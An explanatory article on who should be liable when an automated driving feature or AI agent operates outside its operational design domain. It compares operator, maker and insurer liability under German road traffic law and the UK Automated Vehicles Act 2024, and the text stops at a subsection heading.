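# Should operators be liable when an AI system fails outside the conditions it was designed for?

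## What an operational design domain is and who counts as an operator

The maker of an automated driving feature designs it for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, and a regulator may approve it only for those conditions. Engineers call these conditions the feature's operational design domain (ODD), or "domain" for short. Suppose a feature approved only for motorways is running on a town street when the car hits a pedestrian who is crossing. The person in the driving seat either switched the feature on in town or left it on after the motorway ended. The maker sold a car that allowed this. If the car belongs to a fleet, a company sent it down that street. Each of them can blame another, but the injured pedestrian had no say in any of these decisions. Who should bear the loss depends a good deal on how the feature came to be running there and whether that contributed to the collision.

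### The domain and the levels of automation

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road and traffic features. One example is a driverless truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and along one prescribed route. Each feature has a single domain, which may combine many conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them hold. A car on the right road at the right speed is still outside its domain if snow is falling and the domain excludes snow.

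The maker sets the limits of a system's operational design domain, usually based on what the technology can do. SAE International adds in a footnote that revenue potential and risk management may also influence them. The limits of the domain therefore don't always match the limits of safe operation, which complicates any rule that treats crossing them as proof of danger.

The same vocabulary sorts features into levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typical human driver could drive). The levels describe who performs the "dynamic driving task", meaning steering, speed control, watching the road and reacting to what is on it. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a person supervises it, does the rest of the watching and reacting, and judges where it is suitable to use. From Level 3 up, the system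 performs the whole task within its domain. Level 3 still depends on a person to take over when prompted, whereas a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help.

SAE International describes all Level 3 and Level 4 features as designed to enforce their own limits, by refusing to start outside the domain and by monitoring its edge while they run. It does not expect this of Level 2 features. So if the motorway feature is Level 2, it can run in town without any malfunction, and it was up to the driver to judge whether to use it there. If it is Level 3, the block on using it in town was missing or faulty, or somebody had defeated it, before the pedestrian appeared.

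That inference should not carry too much weight, because J3016 imposes no requirements and a level records the maker's design intention, which no set of tests can conclusively verify. A maker that designs its feature for constant supervision places it at Level 2, where nobody expects a block. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They found a gap between what the scheme offers and what these groups understand and need, although they did not think a clearly better scheme would be easy to propose. Legislators need not adopt the levels. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission declined to tie their reforms to a level and instead proposed a legal test of whether the feature can drive safely and legally while no individual monitors the road,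 the vehicle or the way it drives.

### How a system comes to be outside its domain

A feature can be outside its domain because someone started it there, because the car travelled out, or because conditions changed around the car. For convenience, we call all three cases domain exits, although a feature that was started outside its domain hasn't strictly exited it.

A user chooses where to start a feature, and a Level 2 feature may allow them to start it outside its operational design domain. Above Level 2, that should be possible only if the system is faulty or the user tricks it. The two Law Commissions imagine a user who blows a hairdryer on a temperature sensor to start a system designed to stay off in freezing weather. They also imagine a user whose terms of use forbid the feature in heavy rain, and who must judge whether the rain is heavy or moderate. Both may end up starting the feature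 outside its domain, but the user with the hairdryer can hardly claim it was an honest mistake.

A car can leave its operational design domain after the feature was properly engaged, as when a motorway ends. A map can show that end well in advance, which gives the system time to act. At Level 3, the system issues what UK law calls a transition demand, a timed demand that the person take control. At Level 4, it may alert the person in the driving seat, and if that person is asleep, it performs the fallback itself. Fallback means what happens when a system cannot continue normally, whether a handover, a safe stop or a call for help.

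Changing conditions are harder, because a system can leave its domain without anyone choosing to take it outside. Snow may begin, or lane markings may disappear. Less obviously, a feature built for motorway traffic jams leaves its domain when the traffic clears. The moment of exit is also not always clear. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. The feature keeps driving over a short stretch of faded lines by using other sensors, a digital map or the car in front, but asks the person to take over if the lines stay obscured for longer. SAE does not necessarily count the short stretch as an exit, because the system determines when a change calls for fallback. It also accepts that a system may run outside its domain briefly while it performs the fallback.

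This makes sense to an engineer, but it would be awkward for a court examining a crash, because the software that may have misjudged the road also determined when the car needed to stop or hand over control. The maker may have intended the car to spend a few seconds outside the domain, but is less likely to have intended several minutes on a town street.

### A failure outside the domain, or because of it

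A car may crash outside its domain for unrelated reasons. SAE International treats system failures and domain exits as separate triggers for fallback, and this distinction is just as useful for liability. Suppose a car is using a motorway feature on a town street when its brakes fail because a component is worn. They would have failed on the motorway too. But if everything works and the car hits someone stepping off a kerb, because the maker intended the feature for roads without pedestrians and never prepared the software for them, the collision happened because the car was outside its domain.

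A better way to separate these cases is to ask whether the harm came from the hazard that the limit was meant to exclude. Asking whether the crash would have happened "but for" the domain exit does not separate them, because the car would never have met this pedestrian if it had stayed on the motorway, whichever part failed. A commercial limit may not be meant to exclude any hazard. Suppose a maker confines a feature to one city because it expects too few customers in the next, and the car crashes just over the boundary on a kind of road it handles every day. The domain exit then explains very little about the crash, and holding the operator liable merely for crossing the boundary would enforce the maker's business decision.

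### Who the operator is

SAE International deliberately leaves "operator" undefined and warns that the word may have legal meanings that differ from technical ones. A workable definition is whoever puts a system to use and decides where and when it runs. This definition covers people and companies that differ greatly in their ability to prevent a crash.

The most familiar operator is the person in the driving seat, but even this person's role changes with the level of automation. At Level 2 they are a driver, who should see a pedestrian and brake. At Level 3 they are a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise the system and may reasonably notice nothing until it issues a request to take over. At Level 4 they are a passenger. The feature's design and instructions determine these roles, so a Level 3 user who improperly falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, despite failing to perform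 that role.

How much a Level 3 user must do is disputed. Under SAE International's vocabulary, the user must respond to an evident failure such as a tyre blow-out, even without a request from the system. The two Law Commissions thought this was too much to expect of someone who has been told not to pay attention, and noted that even fully engaged drivers often fail to recover from a blow-out. The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has its own term, "user-in-charge", for a person who sits in position to control the vehicle while an authorised feature drives it.

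A fleet company may have nobody in the vehicle. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international version of J3016, uses the term "dispatching entity" for an organisation that checks that each vehicle is ready, engages the driving system and disengages it at the end of service. Fleet work can also include selecting routes, maintaining vehicles and dealing with the police. Remote staff may tell a stationary car that the object ahead is an empty bag, or give it a new path around roadworks, but in that role they do not steer. The company therefore has great influence over whether a car goes near the edge of its domain, but very little over what happens in the last second before a collision. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) recommends to the UK government that both the maker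 and the fleet operator monitor whether vehicles are operating within their domain.

A business that runs an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) is also an operator. It picks the task, grants access to accounts and files, and decides how long the agent may run unattended. But a general-purpose agent's design limits are less definite than those of a driving system built only for motorways, and the developer of the underlying model may later change how the agent behaves. The business can therefore decide when to use the agent but has no clear way to know which uses fall outside its design.

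Some lawyers have tried to account for differences in control when defining the operator. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, defines the operator as the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it. The group recognised that two parties may fit this definition. A "frontend operator" primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. A "backend operator" continuously defines its features and provides essential support. Where both exist, the group would hold the one with more control over the risks strictly liable.

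In the town street example, the frontend operator is the car's owner or the fleet company. The backend operator may well be the maker, if it updates the software and could use an update to block the feature in town. A law that makes "the operator" liable can therefore make the maker liable. Who counts as an operator depends largely on the word "control", which SAE International strongly discourages because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. Choosing the street, being able to brake, and being able to write the code that keeps the feature off in town are all forms of control, and three different parties may hold them in the pedestrian's case.

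### The kinds of liability

Criminal liability is mainly meant to punish the offender, not to compensate the pedestrian. The state prosecutes, and a conviction may bring a fine, a driving ban or prison. A Level 2 driver can be charged with careless or dangerous driving, much like the driver of any other car. For authorised self-driving features, the two Law Commissions recommended that the user-in-charge not be liable for offences arising from the driving task while the feature is on, unless they had overridden or interfered with the system.

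Civil liability determines who pays for the harm, ordinarily through negligence. The pedestrian has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would give operators duties to choose the right system for the task, to monitor it and to maintain it. A person who starts a motorway feature in town seems to have chosen the wrong system for the task, at least if they knew or should have known its limit. If nobody was careless, the pedestrian may get nothing. In *UKJT consultation*, a note on liability for AI harms in English law, the law firm CMS writes that without negligence or a promised result, losses "usually lie where they fall".

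Under strict liability, even a careful defendant is liable, but the claimant must still connect the injury to the activity or thing for which the defendant is responsible. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered strict liability appropriate where people operate a technology outside private settings and it may typically cause significant harm. A car on a public street is an easy example, unlike an AI agent that sorts one company's invoices.

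Product liability is strict liability for defective products, and it falls mainly on the maker. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, which roughly means less safe than people were entitled to expect, but need not prove that the maker was careless. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability for death, personal injury and certain property damage, subject to some defences. A faulty sensor could be a defect, and so, arguably, could the lack of a block to keep the motorway feature off in town. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that it is unclear how the rules apply to IT systems and that the Law Commission is consulting on reform.

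These forms of liability can apply to the same crash. If the driver was negligent and the car was defective, the pedestrian has a claim against both the driver and the manufacturer. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted fault liability, strict liability for risks and product liability to continue side by side. It noted that people liable for the same damage are usually jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide it afterwards. The person who pays the pedestrian may therefore not be the one who finally bears the loss.

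There are four competing answers to who should be liable when a system fails outside its domain. One is the operator, who decided to run the system in that place and at that time. Another is the maker, who would be responsible for how the system drives whenever it is driving, including for having let it drive there. Under a third, an insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The fourth depends on whether the maker could reasonably have expected the misuse. If it could and failed to guard against it, the maker bears the loss, and if it could not, the operator does.

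## The case for making the operator pay

When a car using a motorway-only driving feature hits a pedestrian in town, nobody was in a better position than the driver to know that the car was in town. The manual restricted the feature to motorways, but the driver used it in town because it suited them, and could easily have switched it off. The maker may have sold the car years earlier and had no control over where it was driven. The argument for making the operator pay starts from these facts, and it is hard to dispute in a simple case like this one.

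The main argument is that the operator chooses which roads a driving system is used on and how often, even though the maker determines how it behaves there. For a fleet company, that choice is a business decision. If a delivery firm makes money by sending vehicles down a street their driving system was not designed for, and somebody else pays for the crashes, the firm has a financial incentive to keep sending them.

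The operator also benefits from the use. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) explains Germany's strict liability for vehicles on this basis. Running a vehicle exposes other people to risk, which society accepts on the condition that whoever benefits from the vehicle pays when harm results. Germany applies the same idea to aircraft, animals, railways and power plants. But this argument applies equally to crashes inside and outside the operational design domain, so it can't explain why leaving that domain should matter.

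An operator who knows about a system's limit and crosses it takes a risk that the maker declined to take, which can justify making the operator pay. This argument is persuasive when the operator can easily check the limit, as with "motorways only". It is much less persuasive for "not in heavy rain", because a driver can misjudge in good faith whether the rain is heavy.

Finally, operators know things that makers cannot. A haulage company may know that one lane floods after an hour of rain, that the school near the depot lets out at 3.15, and that the farm opposite leaves mud on the road every October. The maker's map probably includes the school but not the mud. No maker could write every such fact into a domain, and the operator usually hears first when something changes. A similar idea partly underlies the EU AI Act's requirement that businesses deploying high-risk AI systems follow the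 provider's instructions.

These arguments apply better to the haulage company than to a private driver, because the company has route planners, records and a safety budget, while a private driver has only a manual and may not have read it.

### German road traffic law

Germany has built its law on automated driving around the operator. According to a research paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, Level 3 driving had to be considered unlawful or at least problematic before 2016 because it allowed the driver to turn to other things. Legislators amended the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) in 2017 to allow automated functions with a driver on board, and again in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. They kept the existing arrangement, in which a vehicle's keeper and driver are liable to the victim, and left manufacturers to product liability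 law. The Act's current text, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz and including amendments up to 12 May 2026, refers to "automated" functions, where earlier versions had "highly or fully automated".

The keeper (*Halter*) is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and decides what happens to it. They usually pay its running costs but need not own it, since a bank may hold the title until they repay a loan. A private motorist is often both keeper and driver. In a company fleet, the company is normally the keeper and an employee the driver, so "the operator" is two parties.

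Section 1a makes it lawful to drive with an automated function if the driver uses it as intended. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), from the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), gives the example of a motorway system, which a driver may not use on a country road. The manufacturer has considerable influence over what counts as intended use. When the original bill appeared, Pinsent Masons' *Germany introduces law permitting automated vehicles* reported that drivers would have to follow the manufacturer's instructions on intended use. The manufacturer must also make a binding declaration, in a system description, that the car meets the Act's technical requirements.

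One of those requirements is that the car can alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the system description. Section 1a does not require the car to block such use, although the separate approval rules for a particular system may. Under section 1a alone, a car could warn its driver that the feature is not meant for towns and still keep driving itself through a town.

Under Section 1b, a driver who has switched on the automated function may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay if the system signals them to, or if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for intended use no longer hold. A driver who stays in automated mode after the motorway ends has probably breached this duty, even if the car gave no signal. Gradually fading lane markings are a harder case, because a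 driver who may lawfully look away is less likely to notice them. The fairness of the duty depends on whether people can in fact take over in time.

Under section 7, the keeper must compensate anyone injured by the vehicle's operation, and pay for damaged property, whether or not the keeper did anything wrong. The keeper is not liable if they prove force majeure, but according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this does not normally include technical defects or automation errors. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer.

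A company also can't avoid liability under section 7 by telling its employees to use the feature only on motorways. The Act makes the user liable instead of the keeper when somebody takes the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, unless the keeper employs the user to drive it or has handed it over to them. The keeper remains liable alongside an unauthorised user if the keeper's own fault made the use possible.

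The keeper's liability is therefore the same inside the domain and outside it. The domain matters more for the driver, who is also liable under Section 18 unless they can show that they were not at fault. Section 1a treats the person who switches on an automated function as the driver even while the car steers itself, so they can't simply reply that the software was driving. A driver will struggle to prove that they took care if they started a motorway feature in town, but has a much better chance if the car followed fading lane lines without prompting them to take over.

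Section 12 caps what the keeper and driver owe under the Act. If automated driving causes the harm, the limit is €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one event and €2 million for property, double the usual amounts. A driver at fault may also face unlimited liability under the Civil Code, but in an automated car there may be no such driver. Pütz and colleagues give the example of a car that collided with a train, which derailed and hit another train. Ten people died, about 80 were injured, and the insured loss was about €30 million, which they describe as the highest recorded in motor liability insurance. If a software fault in an automated car caused such a crash in Germany, the victims would have to pursue the maker separately for anything above the caps.

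#### Vehicles without a driver

For driverless vehicles, the Act creates the role of technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the whole journey, because their duties under section 1f arise mainly when the vehicle sends them something to act on, such as a proposed manoeuvre or a signal to deactivate it. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, supervisors are liable under the ordinary law of negligence, so a victim has to prove that the supervisor was at fault. The keeper must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The keeper must also take out additional insurance for the supervisor's liability (Library of Congress, 2021), and so pays for the cover whether the victim sues the keeper or the supervisor.

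The operator also has less freedom to choose where a driverless vehicle runs, because the vehicle may operate only in an area that the responsible public authority has approved. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how federal states and municipalities take part in that approval. The vehicle must also detect its own technical limits. If it reaches one of them or the edge of the approved area, it must stop by itself in the safest possible place.

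This makes the argument from choice weaker for driverless vehicles than for cars with a driver. If a driverless vehicle keeps going beyond its approved area, it has malfunctioned or somebody has interfered with it, and a careful keeper may have had no way to stop it. German law still makes the keeper pay the victim. The argument from benefit can justify that rule, but not on the grounds that the keeper knew the limit.

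#### The record of who was driving

All of these rules depend on knowing whether the person or the system was in control. Section 63a requires a car with an automated function to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. After a crash involving the car, its keeper must arrange for the data to reach anyone who needs it for a claim.

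If a driver switched on the motorway feature in town, the stored position should prove it. The record is less useful if the driver switched the feature on properly and the car then left the motorway without asking them to take over, because it would show where the system took control but not necessarily where the car went afterwards. The record also need not include the weather, so proof that snow was falling may have to come from elsewhere. For driverless vehicles, section 1g requires the keeper to store much more, including weather conditions and any outside commands the vehicle receives.

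These rules have had little testing in practice. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026. The authorities had approved two Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but both companies announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them.

Shenzhen in China puts operators in a similar position. *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, describes the city's 2022 rules. The driver compensates the victim when a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle is at fault. For a Level 5 vehicle, the owner or manager pays and can then recover the money from the maker if there was a defect. Shanghai's Pudong district and Wuhan tend to hold the enterprise liable when a vehicle runs unmanned. Roussou and colleagues consider the German Act a strong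 model and prefer its uniform rules to China's, which vary locally. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, largely protects the user-in-charge from criminal prosecution for the way an authorised feature drives.

### Prescribing outside the licence

Doctors have long had to decide, as AI operators do, whether to use a product in ways it wasn't intended for. A regulator licenses a medicine for particular conditions, doses and groups of patients, based on evidence from the maker. In the UK and the United States, a doctor may lawfully prescribe it outside those terms, which is called off-label use. This is common in children's medicine, because makers have often tested their drugs only on adults.

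A doctor is not liable for harming a patient merely because the prescription was off-label. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a doctor must also take reasonable care to tell the patient about material risks. The licence covers the uses for which the maker has shown the drug to be safe and effective. For other uses, the doctor relies on professional judgement and knowledge of the patient, much as the haulage company relies on its knowledge of the lane.

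Regulators also generally forbid drug companies from promoting medicines for unlicensed uses. Without that rule, a company could profit from sales for those uses while disclaiming the risk. The same concern would arise if a car maker's manual restricted a driving feature to motorways but its advertisement showed a car using the feature in a town.

The comparison supports holding operators responsible for their decisions, but not making them pay automatically. A doctor who prescribes off-label with proper care is not liable, whereas the keeper of a car in Germany is liable however careful they were. The medical profession also accepts that going beyond the approved use is sometimes the best option. There are a few such cases in driving, such as when someone suddenly feels faint just after leaving the motorway and may be right to keep the feature on until the car can stop. Section 1a doesn't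 obviously allow for this, although a court might take it into account when deciding whether the driver was at fault.

A more serious difference is who bears the risk. A patient can discuss the treatment and stands to gain from it, but a pedestrian has no say in how the car is used and gets no benefit from it. This favours stricter liability on the road than in the clinic. A doctor also has years of training, whereas very few drivers know how their car's software detects pedestrians. The closest match to the doctor is a fleet company whose engineers have tested a new route and recorded why they think it is safe, or a business that has done the same before giving an AI agent an unfamiliar task.

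### Who can prevent the crash more cheaply

Economists who study liability focus more on how a rule will change behaviour than on who deserves to pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider" (or "least-cost avoider"), the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution.

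Suppose that a trip outside the domain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is £100 per trip. The operator could prevent half of that harm by checking the route and watching the road. This would take £20 worth of time and attention, for a net gain of £30. Alternatively, the maker could install a technical lock that stops the feature from running outside the domain. The lock costs £2 per trip and prevents 90% of the harm, for a net gain of £88. On these illustrative figures, the maker should bear the loss.

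The operator should instead bear the loss when only the operator can know about the hazard, such as the mud outside the depot. In that case, the same £20 of care prevents 90% of the harm, for a net gain of £70. The £2 lock has no information about mud, so it prevents only 10% of the harm, for a net gain of £8.

In practice, a trip may involve both kinds of hazard, and both parties can take precautions. Suppose that the two precautions work independently, so that each prevents its usual share of whatever harm the other leaves. The net gains per trip are then:

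| Source of the £100 of expected harm | Operator's care only | Maker's lock only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazards that the lock can deal with | £30 | £88 | £73 |
| Hazards that only the operator can know of | £70 | £8 | £69 |
| Half from each | £50 | £48 | £71 |

When all the harm comes from one kind of hazard, the second precaution costs more than it saves. But in this example, both precautions are worthwhile whenever hazards that only the operator can know of account for between about 20% and 98% of the expected harm. Looking for a single cheapest avoider can therefore leave a worthwhile precaution untaken.

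Supporters of operator liability can reply that an operator who bears the whole loss will want a lock too. A fleet company facing £100 of expected harm per trip would pay £2 to remove most of it, and could require the lock in its purchase contract. This applies the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people who can bargain easily will arrive at the efficient precaution whichever of them is liable. A private buyer, however, doesn't know the odds of a crash and can't negotiate over a car's software.

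The economist Steven Shavell gives a better reason to make operators strictly liable. His "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do an activity from how much of it they do. Suppose a delivery trip is worth £40 to a firm, and the firm spends £20 on care, which cuts the expected harm from £100 to £50. The firm gains £20 from the trip, but society loses £30. Under a negligence rule, the firm owes nothing because it was careful, so it makes the trip. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the remaining harm, so it would cancel the trip. Negligence law does little to prevent such trips because courts rarely ask whether a careful driver's journey was worth making.

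The maker has much less influence over individual trips. It can raise the price of the car or charge for each use, but it doesn't know which deliveries are worth the risk. However, the operator may have little influence over how the system drives. Pütz and colleagues point out that the keeper of a fully autonomous vehicle can do little more than maintain it and install software updates, so they think more of the liability should shift to the maker.

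They also consider the German lawyer Armbrüster's argument that the allocation makes little practical difference, because keepers will pay either through insurance premiums or through the price of the car. They reply that if makers bear the cost, less reliable cars become more expensive and harder to sell, which rewards makers for testing cars before selling them. This seems right, although insurers could achieve some of the same effect by charging higher premiums for models that crash more often.

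### Limits that exist only on paper

The maker sets the domain stated in the manual, though the argument so far has treated that domain as a given. If the maker's liability stops where the stated domain stops, the maker can reduce its liability by stating a narrower one.

In the earlier example, a maker that is liable for the whole £100 of expected harm will install the £2 lock, because it then bears only £12, made up of the lock and the £10 of harm that the lock fails to prevent. If the maker can escape liability by excluding the same trip in the manual, one extra sentence costs almost nothing and reduces its share from £100 to zero. The expected harm is still £100 if operators carry on as before, and they or their victims bear it. The maker may even prefer not to install the lock, since a feature that works everywhere could be easier to sell than one that often refuses to start.

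Vague limits would best serve a maker trying to shift liability to the driver. If a manual rules out "complex traffic" or "poor visibility", the maker can argue after a great many crashes that the system was used outside its limits, but the driver gets little help deciding beforehand when to use it. The same wording could affect the driver's legal position in Germany, where the intended use determines whether they drove lawfully and bears on whether they can rebut the presumption of fault. Makers would therefore have a motive to write vague limits, though this isn't evidence that they have done so.

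One reply is that a maker loses customers if it sets a narrow domain, but buyers care about limits that stop them from using a feature. A line in the manual that the car does not enforce is unlikely to put many of them off. BMW's withdrawal of its Level 3 system gives the reply some support. The system worked at up to 60 km/h and added about €6,000 to the price of the car. According to press reports collected by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, BMW complained that cost and demand did not match, and the limited conditions in which drivers could use the system were part of the problem.

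Regulators could also take the decision about a system's limits away from the maker, as Germany partly does when public authorities approve the areas for driverless vehicles. For cars with a driver, the maker still writes the system description, although the function must meet approval rules. According to a report from the Deutscher Bundestag, meeting the technical conditions of section 1a is up to the makers. A regulator may also help less than it first appears, because its main concern is whether the system is safe within the stated limits, and it has little reason to reject a domain for being too narrow.

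Existing law already limits how far a maker can escape liability by writing narrow conditions of use into the manual. Pütz and colleagues note that, under German product liability law, whether a product is defective depends partly on the use its maker should reasonably expect, which may include use against the instructions. The keeper's insurer is the obvious party to bring a claim, but Pütz and colleagues doubt that insurers will always be keen, since moving losses to makers would shrink the market for motor insurance. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages add that these claims often fail because the insurer can't prove what went wrong in the software. If so, specifying a narrow domain could still help the maker in practice, even where it isn't a legal defence.

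The best reply is to narrow the rule. The operator, rather than the maker, would bear the loss for crossing a limit only if the operator could have checked the limit at the time and the maker had no cheap way to enforce it. The haulage company would then pay for sending a vehicle down a lane it knew to be muddy, assuming the vehicle's instructions excluded slippery roads. Using the motorway feature in town is different, because a map and a simple lock could have disabled the feature there. The driver was still careless and may owe the pedestrian damages, but the maker would have to share the loss. If the maker had installed a sound lock and the driver had deliberately defeated it, the case for making the driver bear the whole loss would be very strong.

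## The case for making the maker answer, as in the UK Automated Vehicles Act

Only the maker can build in a lock that stops a motorway driving feature from being used in town, and the lock may cost very little. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this logic. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, even outside the conditions the feature was designed for. A company named in advance answers to the regulator instead. The Act mostly covers criminal liability and regulation. An injured pedestrian is compensated mainly through a 2018 statute under which the insurer pays first.

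### Why the Law Commissions protected the user

The Act grew out of a 2022 report by the two Law Commissions, one for England and Wales and the other for Scotland. They reasoned that if makers tell users they needn't pay attention to the driving, the state can't prosecute those users for failing to pay attention. They called this immunity an "essential plank" of their scheme. In response to their consultation, the law firm DAC Beachcroft added that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to watch the road anyway, which would defeat much of the purpose of the self-driving feature.

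This explains the immunity on a motorway, but not why it should continue in town. Under orders issued in April 2021, French law limits immunity to drivers who followed the system's terms of use when they switched it on. DAC Beachcroft and the consultancy KPMG similarly wanted Britain to deny immunity to users who wrongly switch on a feature where it can't drive itself.

The Law Commissions considered and rejected the French rule. They feared it might encourage manufacturers to deflect responsibility with ever longer lists of conditions, leaving users to interpret terms such as "heavy rain". They also thought it unrealistic to expect people to check such a list before pressing a button, since people will expect automated driving to be easier than ordinary driving.

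Their alternative was "safe by design", meaning that a feature should not operate outside its domain. If the rain is too heavy, it should be impossible to switch the feature on. They took this from a 2018 resolution of the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which states that automated driving systems should "only operate within their ODD". A user who can switch the feature on can then reasonably assume that the conditions are suitable.

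The user's immunity matters outside the domain mainly when a lock fails, because a working lock stops the feature from running there unless someone defeats it. The Law Commissions argue that the maker, who designed the lock, should answer for that failure rather than the user who relied on it. Their exception for users who override the system would cover someone who installs rogue software or puts a weight on the driving seat so that the car detects a person there.

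### What the Act requires of the maker

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts with a "self-driving test", much like the one the Law Commissions proposed. To pass, a car must have a feature that its maker designed to drive it without anyone monitoring, and the feature must be able to do so safely and legally. Section 1(3) ties the test to where and in what circumstances the car is intended to travel, so the same car can pass for motorways but fail for town streets.

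If a feature passes, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise the vehicle. Under section 4(3), the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances for which the feature passed, how to engage and disengage it, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. The domain therefore becomes part of a public decision. The maker will no doubt propose the domain's limits, but it can't narrow them afterwards by changing the manual.

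Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the test. The ASDE may be the car manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture. A public register names the ASDE, which settles in advance a question that the manufacturer and its software supplier might otherwise dispute after a crash. The ASDE must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. In the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), financial soundness includes having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties. A car may still outlast its ASDE, so the Act includes a backstop procedure for authorisations whose ASDE is defunct.

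The ASDE's duty does not clearly cover every domain exit. The vehicle must continue to satisfy the self-driving test, but that test concerns the places where the maker intends it to drive itself. A car that drives well on motorways and badly in town may still pass the test for motorway use. A regulator could reply that a feature isn't safe on motorways if it can't recognise where one ends. That argument is persuasive when the car drives itself off the motorway and into town, but less so when someone switches the feature on in town. A clear duty to stay within the domain would have to come from the "authorisation requirements" that the Secretary of State can impose under section 5. Without one, the Act would protect the user when the car drives itself outside its domain, but wouldn't clearly require anyone to prevent that.

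The Act is more specific about leaving the domain during a journey. If a feature must be able to issue a transition demand, section 7 requires rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the user can perceive the demand and has enough time to take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must deal safely with the situation if the user doesn't take over before the time runs out.

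#### Sanctions

The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the ASDE's agreement if the vehicle has breached an authorisation requirement, no longer passes the test everywhere it is authorised, or has committed a traffic infraction. A traffic infraction is, broadly, something that would be an offence or incur a penalty if a human driver did it. This third ground partly fills the gap in the ASDE's duty, because it applies wherever the infraction happened.

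The regulator can also issue compliance notices, redress notices and fines. The ASDE's criminal liability is mainly for giving false information about vehicle safety or withholding it. The offence is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can also be liable. An ASDE that told the regulator everything and still built a poor lock would face regulatory sanctions, but probably not prosecution under these provisions.

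### What the user still answers for

A person whose car is driving itself in town with an authorised motorway feature is still a user-in-charge, because the definition in Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, doesn't mention where the car is. Under section 47, they therefore commit no offence arising from the way the car drives, unless an exception applies.

The immunity in section 47 also covers some offences committed just after the user takes over. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street, so that its user has to take the wheel. They first proposed a defence for drivers who "could not have avoided" the offence, but the Bar Council and others thought this too demanding for someone who had just looked up from something else. Under the Act, the user keeps the immunity if the car caused the problem and their own driving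 met the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

Section 48 lists the exceptions. The user can be liable for how the car drives once a transition period has ended, for where it is parked if they walk away from it, and for unpaid tolls. They also remain liable as a driver for matters other than the driving itself. Section 54 will make it an offence to use the vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, for instance with a badly secured load.

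Under subsections 48(5) and (6), users lose the immunity only if the feature is on outside its authorised locations and circumstances, and they either caused this by deliberately interfering with the vehicle's equipment or knew that someone else had. Being careless about these limits, or even knowing them fully, does not remove the immunity if the car let the user switch the feature on without any interference.

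The Law Commissions recommended a broader exception, which would have ended the immunity whenever a user deliberately interfered with how the system functions. Under the Act, a user who disables a sensor but stays within the authorised locations and circumstances appears to keep the immunity, although the interference may be a separate offence.

The rules on proof also favour the user in these cases. Under section 51, a defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge, and usually that no transition period had expired. They don't have to prove that they left the equipment alone, so the prosecution would presumably have to prove interference. The section also protects someone who relies on an authorisation that the Secretary of State has since changed, for example by narrowing the authorised domain, if they couldn't reasonably be expected to know about the change.

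#### Vehicles with nobody in charge

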